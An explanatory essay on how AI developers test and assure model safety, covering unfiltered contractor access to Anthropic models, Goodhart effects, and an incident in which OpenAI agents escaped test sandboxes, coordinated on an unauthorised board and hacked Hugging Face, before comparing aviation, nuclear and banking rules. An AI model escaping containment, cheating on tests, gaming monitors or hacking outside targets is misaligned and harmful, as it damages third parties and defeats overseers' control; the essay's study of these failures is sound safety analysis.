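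### A filter that was not running

Anthropic tests its biological classifiers rigorously. In October 2026 it reported that its automated attack system had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, across eight forbidden questions and three generations of classifier. Tests like these measure how hard it is to get past a classifier that is switched on.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a disclosure in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic hires outside firms to supply people who talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025, when Anthropic introduced its bioweapon classifiers, until April 2026, none of their conversations with Claude passed through these classifiers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. The outside firms had vetted these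 people, but Anthropic admits that many of the firms could not have screened out even the less skilled kind of attacker it worries about.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked, so nobody reviewing the records could have seen a problem. The two protections failed together, like the separately written programs that Butler and Finelli discussed.

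A small gap can matter more than the quality of the filter. In the chemistry chatbot example, malicious users got a usable recipe in 40 per cent of attempts without the filter and in 2 per cent with it, which brought the estimate down to one injury a year. Suppose a tenth of those users come in by a route that the filter does not cover. The overall success rate is then

$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 5.8\%$$

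and the estimate rises to 2.9 injuries a year, above the company's limit of two. Even a perfect filter on the other nine-tenths would only bring it down to two. More red-teaming of the filter would not reveal any of this. The company would have to send a test request down every route into the model and check that the filter caught it, which is dull work but cheap.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic staff, 378 came from red-teamers, whose job was to attack the model, and 62 came from other people. Employees read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and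 building a weapon takes sustained help.

That is fairly reassuring about ordinary contractors, but less so about red-teamers, whose transcripts would look alarming whether or not they meant harm. By the rule of three, even if 30 transcripts are clean, about one in ten of the rest could still be a problem. Anthropic itself wrote that an attacker could probably have got in by being hired as a red-teamer.

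In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic raised its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low", because the earlier report had not considered the contractors' platforms. It added that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere. thezvi agrees that this is the right thing to worry about, and would guess that anyone who claimed to have beaten the classifiers had literally gone around them.

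Monitoring has similar gaps. According to rud.is, Anthropic's automated monitors cover some kinds of internal traffic in full, but only 0.2 per cent of one broad category in which models use tools. If an agent misbehaves over 100 separate calls, and calls are sampled independently at that rate, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one is checked. In one case, unmonitored agents deleted many computing jobs, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone.

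### Scores that did not support the conclusion

A company can also run its tests properly and then draw a conclusion that the results do not support. In the spring of 2025, the leading developers published results meant to show that their new models were not too dangerous to release. Many of the scores were high, and the documents rarely explained how high scores supported that conclusion.

OpenAI gave its o3 model four tests of biological knowledge and problem-solving. The model nearly saturated one and matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but it did not explain why it judged that o3 had not reached that point or what score would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in this area and published the results of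 six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, the model it had released with extra safeguards, but a less capable model could still be dangerous.

Some of the low scores were doubtful too. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the version before it. METR had already measured 0.51 for that older version. Anthropic cautioned that the figures were not directly comparable, but the gap between its score and METR's for the older model was ten times the gap between its own scores for the two models. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 when it allowed the model several attempts. Meta announced that it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and hacking dangers but published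 no results.

One defence of the companies is that a high bar was appropriate. These tests consist of short, self-contained problems, while real projects take weeks and require people to remember what went wrong earlier. A model could therefore outscore experts and still be of limited use to a novice. The laboratory trial with 153 novices, which found no clear benefit from models of that period, gives this argument some support. So the companies' conclusions may well have been right. But a developer that relies on this argument should say before testing which result would count as dangerous, because otherwise it can explain away any score.

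Reporting has improved since then, at least at Anthropic. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave a full argument for why the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on their own. It was published with one review by colleagues and another by METR. The regular Risk Reports followed. In the August report, Anthropic admitted that its best tests had saturated and included a review by one of its own models, which criticized one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. The model is hardly an independent reviewer, but few companies publish such criticism.

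The evidence has improved less. For Claude Mythos 5.1, the judgement about biological and chemical weapons rested mostly on red-teaming by small groups, and only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for new kinds of weapons, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can stand in for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accepts that its models may give relevant attackers significant help, but finds them below the new threshold. Both statements can be true, but a reader who sees only the second may wrongly conclude that Anthropic has ruled out significant help.

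Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too general for anyone to confirm or refute. She thinks it is premature to discuss auditing these claims, and that companies should first publish much more of the evidence behind them.

### Measures that become targets

When people know how they will be judged, they tend to work on raising their score rather than improving what it is meant to measure. This tendency, often called Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart, can make a measure misleading even if it was good when introduced.

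*Safetywashing* (2024) combined each AI model's results on ordinary ability tests into a single capabilities score, then checked how closely scores on safety benchmarks tracked it. The correlation was strong for about half of the safety benchmarks. A developer could therefore raise its scores on those benchmarks just by training a larger model, and present the result as progress on safety.

Scores on tests of truthfulness, general alignment and resistance to a fixed list of attacks rose with a model's ability. Scores on tests of bias, resistance to attackers who adapt, and whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy were much less closely linked to ability. More capable models did worse on two subjects, because they flattered users more and knew more that would help someone build a weapon.

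A safety benchmark that correlates strongly with general capability can still be useful. The chatbot that recommended a toxic mixture of cleaning products was unsafe because it was bad at chemistry, so a more knowledgeable model would be safer for that user. The correlation becomes a problem when a company credits the improvement to its safety work, or expects it to carry over to dangers that grow with ability. *Safetywashing* also calls alignment theory a counterproductive guide for research, but the correlations don't establish that, because they concern existing benchmarks and not the theories behind them. The study covers models from 2024 or earlier, so the same correlations may not hold today.

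The present worry is about training. Developers test a model for bad behaviour, change the training to reduce it, and test again. Even without any direct training on the test, picking the best score exaggerates the result. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the highest alignment score. Each score is the version's true quality $q$ plus some error. If both follow normal distributions and are independent, a version that scores $s$ points above average has an expected advantage of

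$$E[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of the quality and the error. If the two are equal, only half of the winner's lead is real. Training a model on the measure itself can be worse, because the model may learn whatever produces a good score, including how to recognise the test.

Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. Anthropic's documents show growing concern about this. In February 2026, its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 listed "little significant contamination or Goodhart's Law risk" among its claims. Its April update on Mythos Preview discussed those risks for about three pages. By August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic had disclosed that its mechanism for keeping certain material out of training had failed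 repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into training.

A related leak affected the models' written reasoning, which testers read for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards reasoning that looks harmless, a model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning whatever it does. Anthropic therefore tries to keep the reasoning out of the grading, but thezvi reports that graders still saw it in at least 0.2 per cent of the training episodes for Opus 4.6, 5.1 per cent for Mythos Preview and 2.7 per cent for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic believes this made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring. Several times before, it had thought it had closed almost all such leaks and then found more.

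Developers can protect some tests by keeping them away from the people and programs that shape training, and by looking at them rarely. A protected test still loses some of its value each time a developer changes a model in response to it. Testing for dangerous behaviour is supposed to lead to changes, so developers will always need new tests.

### A test that broke into another company

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an AI agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test with weaker safeguards than customers get, to find out what the models could do. It relied on isolated environments to keep the models off the internet.

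The agents got out, set up an unauthorised message board, shared what they learned, and searched other companies' computers for solutions. They broke into dozens of servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. METR's investigators found that about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

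OpenAI did not notice the break-in at the time. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July, and staff linked the alert to the break-in the next day. One internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet as early as late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant. OpenAI fixed that problem and restarted the tests.

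The design of the test contributed to the harm. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some tasks may have no known solution. Those 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and those allowed the most reasoning were the most likely to turn to the message board. Many had already obtained the right answer by cheating but carried on because they had read that the public version of the test also checks how an agent found its answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the days they spent breaking into another company did not improve their scores. A few agents declined to take part and wrote that the others' behaviour was unethical.

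Anthropic had similar problems. According to thezvi, its tests had given models unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents the models hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to search its records. A later search, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, found that four models had reached the open internet, all in tests built by the same outside partner. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Representative Greg Casar has asked whether anyone at Anthropic or the partner noticed unusual activity before 23 July. His office complains in a follow-up letter that Anthropic's reply did not address the question.

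Between 25 and 28 July, days after OpenAI had made its role public, AISI, a government tester, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with models that were deliberately given internet access and had no normal safeguards. rud.is reports that the models took action against real targets in ten of those runs. The most serious case was an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project.

### What OpenAI changed about its tests

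Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which remaining work could resume. The pause included testing, so for a while the company knew less about its models than it otherwise would have. It moved safety and alignment work to the new, more isolated environments first.

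OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning and actions. It had used them on many training runs and on most internal programming agents, which it considered the riskiest uses, but not on these tests. It now requires monitoring for every training run or evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Monitoring typically adds roughly 20 per cent to computing costs, so a test that used to cost $10,000 would now cost about $12,000, though the overhead varies a lot.

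OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident, specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in it, and a monitor tuned on one incident will do well on that incident. In a simulated version of the incident, Astra never went after a forbidden target. OpenAI had also stepped up training against the behaviours involved, so the result may show a general improvement or a narrower one.

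### Controls that have to come before the result

OpenAI followed the rule that isolation has to come before the test, and it had checked the isolation beforehand, but the agents combined several flaws that nobody knew about. A single barrier is a poor choice for testing whether a model can defeat barriers.

Safeguards that make a capability test safer can also spoil its results. OpenAI found afterwards that models' tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions, but those might also have lowered the scores. But a monitor that alerts a person when the agent leaves its assigned target does not make the agent worse at the task. Testers can therefore remove the safeguards that suppress a model's ability and keep the ones that limit damage. They can also drop impossible tasks, reward agents for stopping,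 and start with a few agents before running thousands.

A developer should also consider the possible harm when deciding whether to run a test. In the earlier invented example, the test saved the developer 0.25 million dollars on average. If it also has a 1 per cent chance of causing 30 million dollars of damage, the expected damage is 0.3 million, more than the test saves, and the developer would do better to skip the test and pay for the safeguards. If monitoring and isolation cut that chance to 0.1 per cent, the expected damage falls to 0.03 million, and the test is worth running if the test and the extra protection together cost less than 0.22 million.

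Nobody knows these probabilities before the test, and results from weaker models will tend to make them look too small. Better isolation alone will not keep up with more capable models either. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra, one of the outside investigators, calls relying only on secure test environments a "losing battle", since agents will be much more capable in six months and will look just as hard for holes if they have the same motivations. She wants developers to train models that have no motivation to cheat. Until somebody can show that a model has no such motivation, testers have to plan as if it does, and secure the test for a more capable model than they expect.

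## How do other fields manage dangers they cannot measure well?

Like AI developers, other industries face dangers that they cannot measure beforehand. Nobody can fly a new aircraft for a billion hours before certifying it, and bank supervisors cannot wait a thousand years to see how bad a once-in-a-thousand-years loss would be. Aviation regulators respond by controlling how companies write software. Nuclear engineers add layers of protection and safety margins, and bank supervisors make banks hold more capital when their risk models perform badly. All three methods have prevented harm but have also failed badly.

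### Rules for writing aircraft software

Flight software would take far too long to test to the required level of safety, so regulators in America and Europe accept evidence about how a company developed it. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published in 2011. Engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed, and the worst outcome determines how strict the rules are.

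| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | How thoroughly tests must cover the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Each condition changes a decision on its own |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Each decision comes out both ways |
| C | Major, with possible injuries or much more work for the crew | 62 | Each statement runs at least once |
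| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No requirement |

Many of the objectives concern traceability. Engineers must link every requirement to the code that implements it and to a test that checks it, and they must account for any code that no requirement called for. At Level A, someone other than the author must check 30 of the 71 objectives.

As an example of the last column, suppose a program sounds a warning if the wheels are up and the aircraft is either low or slow. A single test in which the warning sounds might run every line, which would be enough for Level C. At Level A, testers have to show that each of the three conditions can turn the warning on or off while the other two stay the same.

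None of this produces a failure rate, and DO-178C tells engineers not to infer one from the software level. The belief that careful development makes software safe enough rests on engineering judgement and a good record in service.

The method also depends on getting the first step right. Boeing's 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that could push the nose down. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly. The program relied on one sensor at a time. When the sensor gave false readings on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The software met its requirements, but the requirements and the severity rating were wrong, so testing the code more thoroughly against those requirements would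 not have helped.

### Layers and margins in nuclear power

Engineers designed the first commercial reactors without a good estimate of how often one would melt down. They relied on defence in depth, which the International Atomic Energy Agency now divides into five levels. Good design and construction should prevent faults. Control systems should correct the faults that occur anyway, and emergency systems should handle the accidents the designers planned for. If these fail, operators try to contain a severe accident, and emergency services protect the people nearby.

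Safety margins allow for errors within a layer. American rules require calculations showing that if a nuclear reactor lost coolant, the metal tubes around its fuel would not exceed 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 Celsius), because hotter tubes can become brittle and react rapidly with steam. The traditional method is deliberately pessimistic. It adds 20 per cent to the standard estimate of the heat the fuel gives off after shutdown, and assumes that the most important piece of emergency equipment also fails.

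Probabilistic estimates came later. In 1975 the American *Reactor Safety Study* combined the failure rates of valves, pumps and other parts to estimate how often plants would have serious accidents. Reviewers found that it greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a stuck valve led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The study had identified small leaks of this general kind as an important source of risk, so it was useful for finding weak points even though its totals were unreliable. Since 1995 the commission's policy has been to use such estimates alongside defence in depth.

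Layers protect people only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Suppose three layers each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If a flood also knocks out all three one time in a hundred, the combined rate rises to

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.001 \approx 1.1\%$$

which is eleven times as high. This happened at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. An earthquake cut the plant off from the power grid, and a tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators along with batteries and switchgear. Three reactors melted down. The plant's defences assumed waves of about 6 metres, and those that arrived were about 14 metres high. In 2008 its owner, TEPCO, had calculated that waves could reach 15.7 metres, but it doubted the assumptions behind the figure and asked for further study. A precaution based on the uncertain estimate, such as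 moving some generators to higher ground, might have prevented much of the damage.

### More capital for a worse risk model

Banks can lose large sums when the prices of their investments fall, so supervisors require them to hold capital to absorb the losses. A bank can use its own model to estimate how much capital it needs, but it has a reason to prefer a low estimate. To counter this, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, part of a set of standards agreed by supervisors from many countries, requires each model to be checked against what happened.

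The check uses value at risk (VaR). If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99 per cent level is $10 million, its model implies that it will lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, roughly a year. The number a bank gets puts it in a green, amber or red zone and sets the multiplier for its capital requirement:

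| Exceptions | Zone | Basel multiplier | US multiplier | Chance that an accurate model has at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | 3.00 | 100% |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 3.40 | 10.8% |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 3.50 | 4.1% |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 3.65 | 1.4% |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 3.75 | 0.4% |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 3.85 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.03% |

The American figures come from the rule that the OCC, the federal supervisor of national banks, still applies. Suppose a bank's ten-day VaR has averaged $30 million over the past 60 business days. For this part of its requirement, the bank must hold $90 million if it has had four exceptions or fewer, $109.5 million if it has had seven, and $120 million if it has had ten. The same multiplier applies to a second estimate based on a year of financial stress. The newer Basel multipliers are lower because they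 apply to a different measure of loss, but they rise in almost the same proportions.

The size of each increase has a simple basis. The committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that five exceptions in 250 days suggest a model that covers only 98 per cent of days. The bank should therefore hold enough extra capital to get back to 99 per cent. If daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution, this takes

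$$\frac{z_{0.99}}{z_{0.98}} = \frac{2.326}{2.054} \approx 1.13, \qquad 1.5 \times 1.13 \approx 1.70$$

For ten exceptions, the same calculation gives 1.99. The committee writes that it also considered "fat tails", meaning that extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution implies. But its multipliers are almost exactly what the normal distribution gives, so they seem to include very little extra for fat tails.

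Three zones are necessary because no single cut-off works well. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8 per cent of accurate models but accept 12.8 per cent of models that have three times as many exceptions as they should. With a cut-off of ten, they would almost never reject an accurate model, but they would accept 77.9 per cent of those inaccurate models. In the amber zone, a supervisor can therefore ask for more information while the bank holds extra capital. In the red zone, the multiplier rises automatically, and the supervisor may forbid the bank to use the model.

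Most AI safeguards are meant to get stronger as tests find more danger. Under the Basel rules, by contrast, the increase in a bank's required capital depends on how wrong its risk estimates have been. Two banks that report the same risk have to hold different amounts of capital if one has a worse record of predicting its losses.

Missing evidence also counts against the bank. A day on which it cannot calculate its VaR is an exception. For risks with too few recorded prices to model, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (2020) requires a pessimistic scenario. If the supervisor finds the scenario unacceptable, the bank must assume the maximum possible loss. OpenAI's framework has nearly the opposite effect, since a risk the company cannot measure gets no threshold.

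Even under the Basel rules, nobody can check every risk estimate against results. Banks have to estimate what they would lose from borrowers' defaults in the worst year in a thousand, and the Basel Committee accepts that nobody can directly test the models that produce these estimates. Instead, banks use stress tests and invented scenarios, which must go beyond anything that has happened before. They also may not put any borrower's chance of default below 0.03 per cent a year, however safe the borrower looks. The EU is making an exception for governments, whose chance of default it will set to zero.

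### How the banking rule failed

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, examined the daily records of five large American banks. Before June 2007, the banks had almost no exceptions, and their VaRs were roughly twice as high as they needed to be. During the financial crisis, exceptions occurred in clusters, on between 2.7 and 10 per cent of days, or 7 to 25 a year. The models drew on one to five years of past prices, so they took months to adjust. UBS reported 16 exceptions in 2007, its first since 1998, according to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, an article on the trade site Risk.net.

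Banks' incentives made the problem worse. *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studied large banks in America, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the 0.63 that an accurate model would have produced, but the average was 0.09 before the crisis and 1.52 during it. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. The likely explanation is that banks short of capital reported too little risk, which saved them money immediately, while any penalty would come later, if at all.

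Banks that had just left the green zone had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just inside it. Begley and colleagues argue that a model's quality would not change suddenly at that line, but a bank's incentives do, because it has already incurred many of the costs of leaving the green zone. Exceptions also cluster when markets are turbulent, which could explain some of the gap, but the main result held when they accounted for earlier exceptions. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, also found that banks with little capital choose less cautious modelling methods. AI companies have a similar incentive to be less cautious when they decide whether a model has crossed a costly threshold.

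The response to the crisis has been slow. Supervisors agreed on the newer Basel rules in 2016 and revised them in 2019. Canada and Japan have adopted them. The EU has postponed them to January 2027, and the Bank of England plans to apply the part on banks' own models from January 2028. In the United States, the rules were still not final on 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

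The rules have also become weaker. A second test in them checks whether a trading desk's risk model prices its investments in much the same way as the bank's main systems. A desk that fails badly cannot use the model to set its capital. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) on market risk makes this test a monitoring exercise until the end of 2029. The Commission says that desks were failing for reasons that might have nothing to do with a bad model, and that other countries had already made the test non-binding. Anthropic gave similar reasons, unreliable tests and less cautious rivals, for loosening its own commitments.

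### What these fields still measure

These industries still measure a great deal. Aircraft makers measure how much of the code their tests cover and how often hardware fails, and airlines report faults in service. Nuclear operators regularly start their backup generators to see whether they work, and the results feed into the probabilistic estimates. Banks compare a prediction with the actual result every trading day.

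Drug trials are too small to reveal every rare side effect, so doctors and manufacturers keep reporting problems after a drug goes on sale. Weidinger and colleagues describe how an American reporting system helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause inflammation of the heart muscle. Health officials then added a warning and adjusted the dosage advice for boys and young men aged 12 to 17, who were most affected.

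These fields measure frequent events, such as pump faults and ordinary trading losses, and use rules or reserves to cover rare disasters. AI developers could likewise measure how often a filter stops working or how long staff take to respond to an alarm. These figures would show whether the safeguards were in working order, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

### What carries over to AI

Several researchers think these methods can be adapted to AI. Ziosi and colleagues point to two 2025 proposals, by Campos and colleagues and by Wisakanto and colleagues, that draw on nuclear power and aviation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* based its scoring criteria on the proposal by Campos and colleagues. It recommends adding a safety margin to each capability threshold, in case a capability appears unexpectedly.

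Its scores suggest that governance transfers more easily than risk analysis. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve developers would score 75 per cent for governance but only 39 per cent for analysing and evaluating risk. One explanation it offers is that governance can follow precedents from other industries, while risk analysis may need methods researchers are still developing. Even in governance, AI developers fall far short of those precedents. The OCC requires banks to have a risk unit independent of their traders, to have models checked by people who did not build them or subject the checks to independent review, and to carry out an internal audit every year. Seven of the twelve AI developers scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, though a company could fix both without any progress in testing.

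DO-178C is much harder to apply to a model. It depends on tracing each piece of code to a requirement, and nobody writes a requirement for each of the numbers a model learns in training. Weidinger and colleagues add that a generative AI system's outputs are difficult to trace back to particular design choices. It's also unclear where the system ends. Aircraft software has a defined job, but Ziosi and colleagues note that what an advanced model can do depends on its prompts, its tools and the products that other companies build around it.

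Developers could write the conventional software around a model to aviation standards. Filters are often models themselves, but the code that sends each request through a filter, checks a customer's identity or keeps a test environment sealed is ordinary code. If Anthropic's engineers had traced the requirement "every outside conversation passes through the filter" to a set of tests, they would probably have found the gap in its bioweapon filters much sooner.

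Layers of defense carry over to AI fairly well, and developers already use them. But attackers look for weak points, which natural hazards such as tsunamis do not, so layers that fail independently against ordinary users may all fail against someone who has studied them. Safety margins are harder to transfer because they need a scale. Engineers can say how far a fuel tube is from 2,200 degrees, but nobody can say how far a model is from a dangerous ability, which is why Anthropic gave up its fixed margin.

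All three fields also learned from long experience, including accidents. AI developers have only a few years of experience, their models change every few months, and some of the accidents they fear could be impossible to recover from. This is a serious objection to copying the other fields' rules, but it is an even stronger objection to relying on tests alone, because tests also need relevant experience.

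The Basel rule might be the most useful of the three, because it penalises a poor record of measurement. Suppose that before a release, a developer sets a limit for each of 40 tests that it is 90 per cent sure outsiders will not exceed with the model within six months. If that confidence is justified, outsiders should exceed about four of the limits. If the errors are independent, there is only a 4 per cent chance that they exceed eight or more. A developer with eight or more limits exceeded could then be required to apply the next level of safeguards early until its predictions improved.

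In practice the errors would not be independent, because one better harness might exceed many of the limits at once. Banks also get a new result from the market every day, while AI developers release a few models a year and may influence how much outsiders can test. A bank's capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, but no single safeguard protects against every danger from AI.

The biggest practical obstacle is that AI developers have no standard safeguards to fall back on. A trading desk whose model has more than 12 exceptions in a year has to use the standardised approach, a common formula written by supervisors. For a similar rule to work in AI, regulators or the industry would first have to agree on default safeguards for developers whose tests have proved unreliable.

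## In what order do different approaches to AI assurance put their controls?

Aviation regulators start with the worst effect a software failure could have, and bank supervisors look at how well a bank has predicted its losses. AI assurance has no agreed starting point. Some approaches begin with who is in charge, and others with a capability threshold, an argument for safety, a list of hazards, or a set of safeguards that every model gets. The order matters most when tests are weak, because controls that a company puts in place before testing remain even if the results turn out to be wrong.

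### Governance first

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the American standards agency's voluntary Risk Management Framework, divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Govern, a company decides how much risk it will tolerate, lists its AI systems, assigns responsibilities and makes its executives responsible for decisions about risk. Under Map, it works out what a system is for, who will use it, which laws apply and what harm could follow, including from unintended uses. By then it should know enough to decide initially whether to build or release the system, even if it has not tested anything. Testing belongs to Measure, and Manage covers what the company does about the risks.

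The order of functions in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is mostly a suggestion. NIST writes that "assuming a governance structure is in place, functions may be performed in any order." It expects most users to go from Govern to Map and then to Measure or Manage, but a company that installs safeguards before measuring anything is still following the framework.

The case for putting Govern first is that a test result is useless unless somebody has the authority to act on it. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft on technology risk in general, similarly makes governance central to all risk management so that senior leaders oversee the work and give it resources. OpenAI had this kind of problem before the Hugging Face break-in, when early signs of trouble did not lead to action, and a better capability test would not have helped.

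ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, also starts with governance. Its requirements cover, in order, the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, "performance evaluation" and improvement. Here "evaluation" means checking whether the management system itself works, through internal audits and reviews by senior managers. Auditors can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate gives little information about what any particular model can do. Ziosi and colleagues note that the standard mainly addresses AI systems with narrow uses. The standard also suggests that a company determine its role, such as producer, provider or customer, but these roles blur when one company builds a model, sells access to it and lets others retrain it.

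Under NIST's framework, a company that cannot measure a risk should document that fact. This is better than dropping the risk from the list, but the framework doesn't include a next step. Under another item, the company should demonstrate that the system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, which it can hardly do for a risk it has recorded as unmeasurable. The likely failure is that a company has a full set of policies, but its committee approves a release because members find no reason to object in the papers they review.

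NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023). According to a notice on the web version, the White House asked for the removal of references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Those changes would not affect the order of the framework's functions.

### Thresholds first

Frontier safety frameworks begin with a list of dangerous capabilities and a threshold for each. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a two-stage process usually follows. In the capability assessment, the developer tests whether a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the developer does a mitigation assessment, applying safeguards, testing how well they work and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

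This order saves the expensive safeguards for the models that need them. It also requires a company to say in advance what it would consider dangerous, which should make an inconvenient result harder to explain away.

Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use thresholds in different ways. Under Meta's framework, if a model crosses a threshold, the company may decide not to release it or to stop developing it, and the framework describes safeguards only in general terms. Anthropic and OpenAI have used something closer to a series of levels, each with stricter protection. This makes it easier to act when a model's risk is uncertain, because the company can move up one level as a precaution, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Under an approach like Meta's, the only precaution may be to cancel the release.

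Evaluation has a larger role in this approach than in any of the others, because developers use it to decide both whether a model needs safeguards and whether those safeguards work. A mistake in the first decision does more damage, because a developer who wrongly concludes that a model needs no safeguards never gets to the second.

The effect of weak tests also depends on what the company has to prove. If a framework requires safeguards unless the company can rule the danger out, weak tests lead to more protection, but they lead to less if it requires safeguards only once the company has confirmed the danger. Two frameworks with the same thresholds and tests could therefore treat a model whose danger is uncertain in opposite ways.

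### Argument first

Whoever writes a safety case first states the conclusion, then works out what evidence would support it. Many industries use safety cases. Ziosi and colleagues report that, for AI, some researchers want them used to argue that the chance of a catastrophe stays below a set limit for as long as a particular release lasts.

The chemistry chatbot company might start with the claim that, over the next six months, offering the chatbot through its own servers will cause harm at a rate of no more than two serious injuries a year from deliberate misuse. It could support this with four narrower claims:

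- Every outside conversation passes through the filter.
- People who try to get past the filter obtain a usable recipe in no more than 2 per cent of attempts.
- Nobody steals the weights.
- When somebody finds a new way round the filter, the company notices and fixes it within days.

Each claim needs different evidence. Red-teaming supports the second, but engineers have to check the first by sending test requests down every route into the model. None of the four claims concerns what the model could do without its filter, so a company that relies on its safeguards may not need a capability evaluation. It would need one to argue that its model was too weak to be dangerous.

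Writing the argument out also lets critics see where it is weak. METR could make precise criticisms of Anthropic's survey of 16 employees because Anthropic had explained what it thought the survey showed.

Confidence drains away quickly in a long argument. If the chatbot company is 95 per cent sure of each claim, and its doubts about them are unrelated, its confidence that all four are true is

$$0.95^4 \approx 81\%$$

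If the doubts are related, the figure could be anywhere from 80 to 95 per cent. That range assumes the four claims are enough, but the company may have missed a fifth, for example that none of its own contractors wants to make a poison. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks. Engineers designed safety cases for mature systems, and they are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model, as the risks in AI are.

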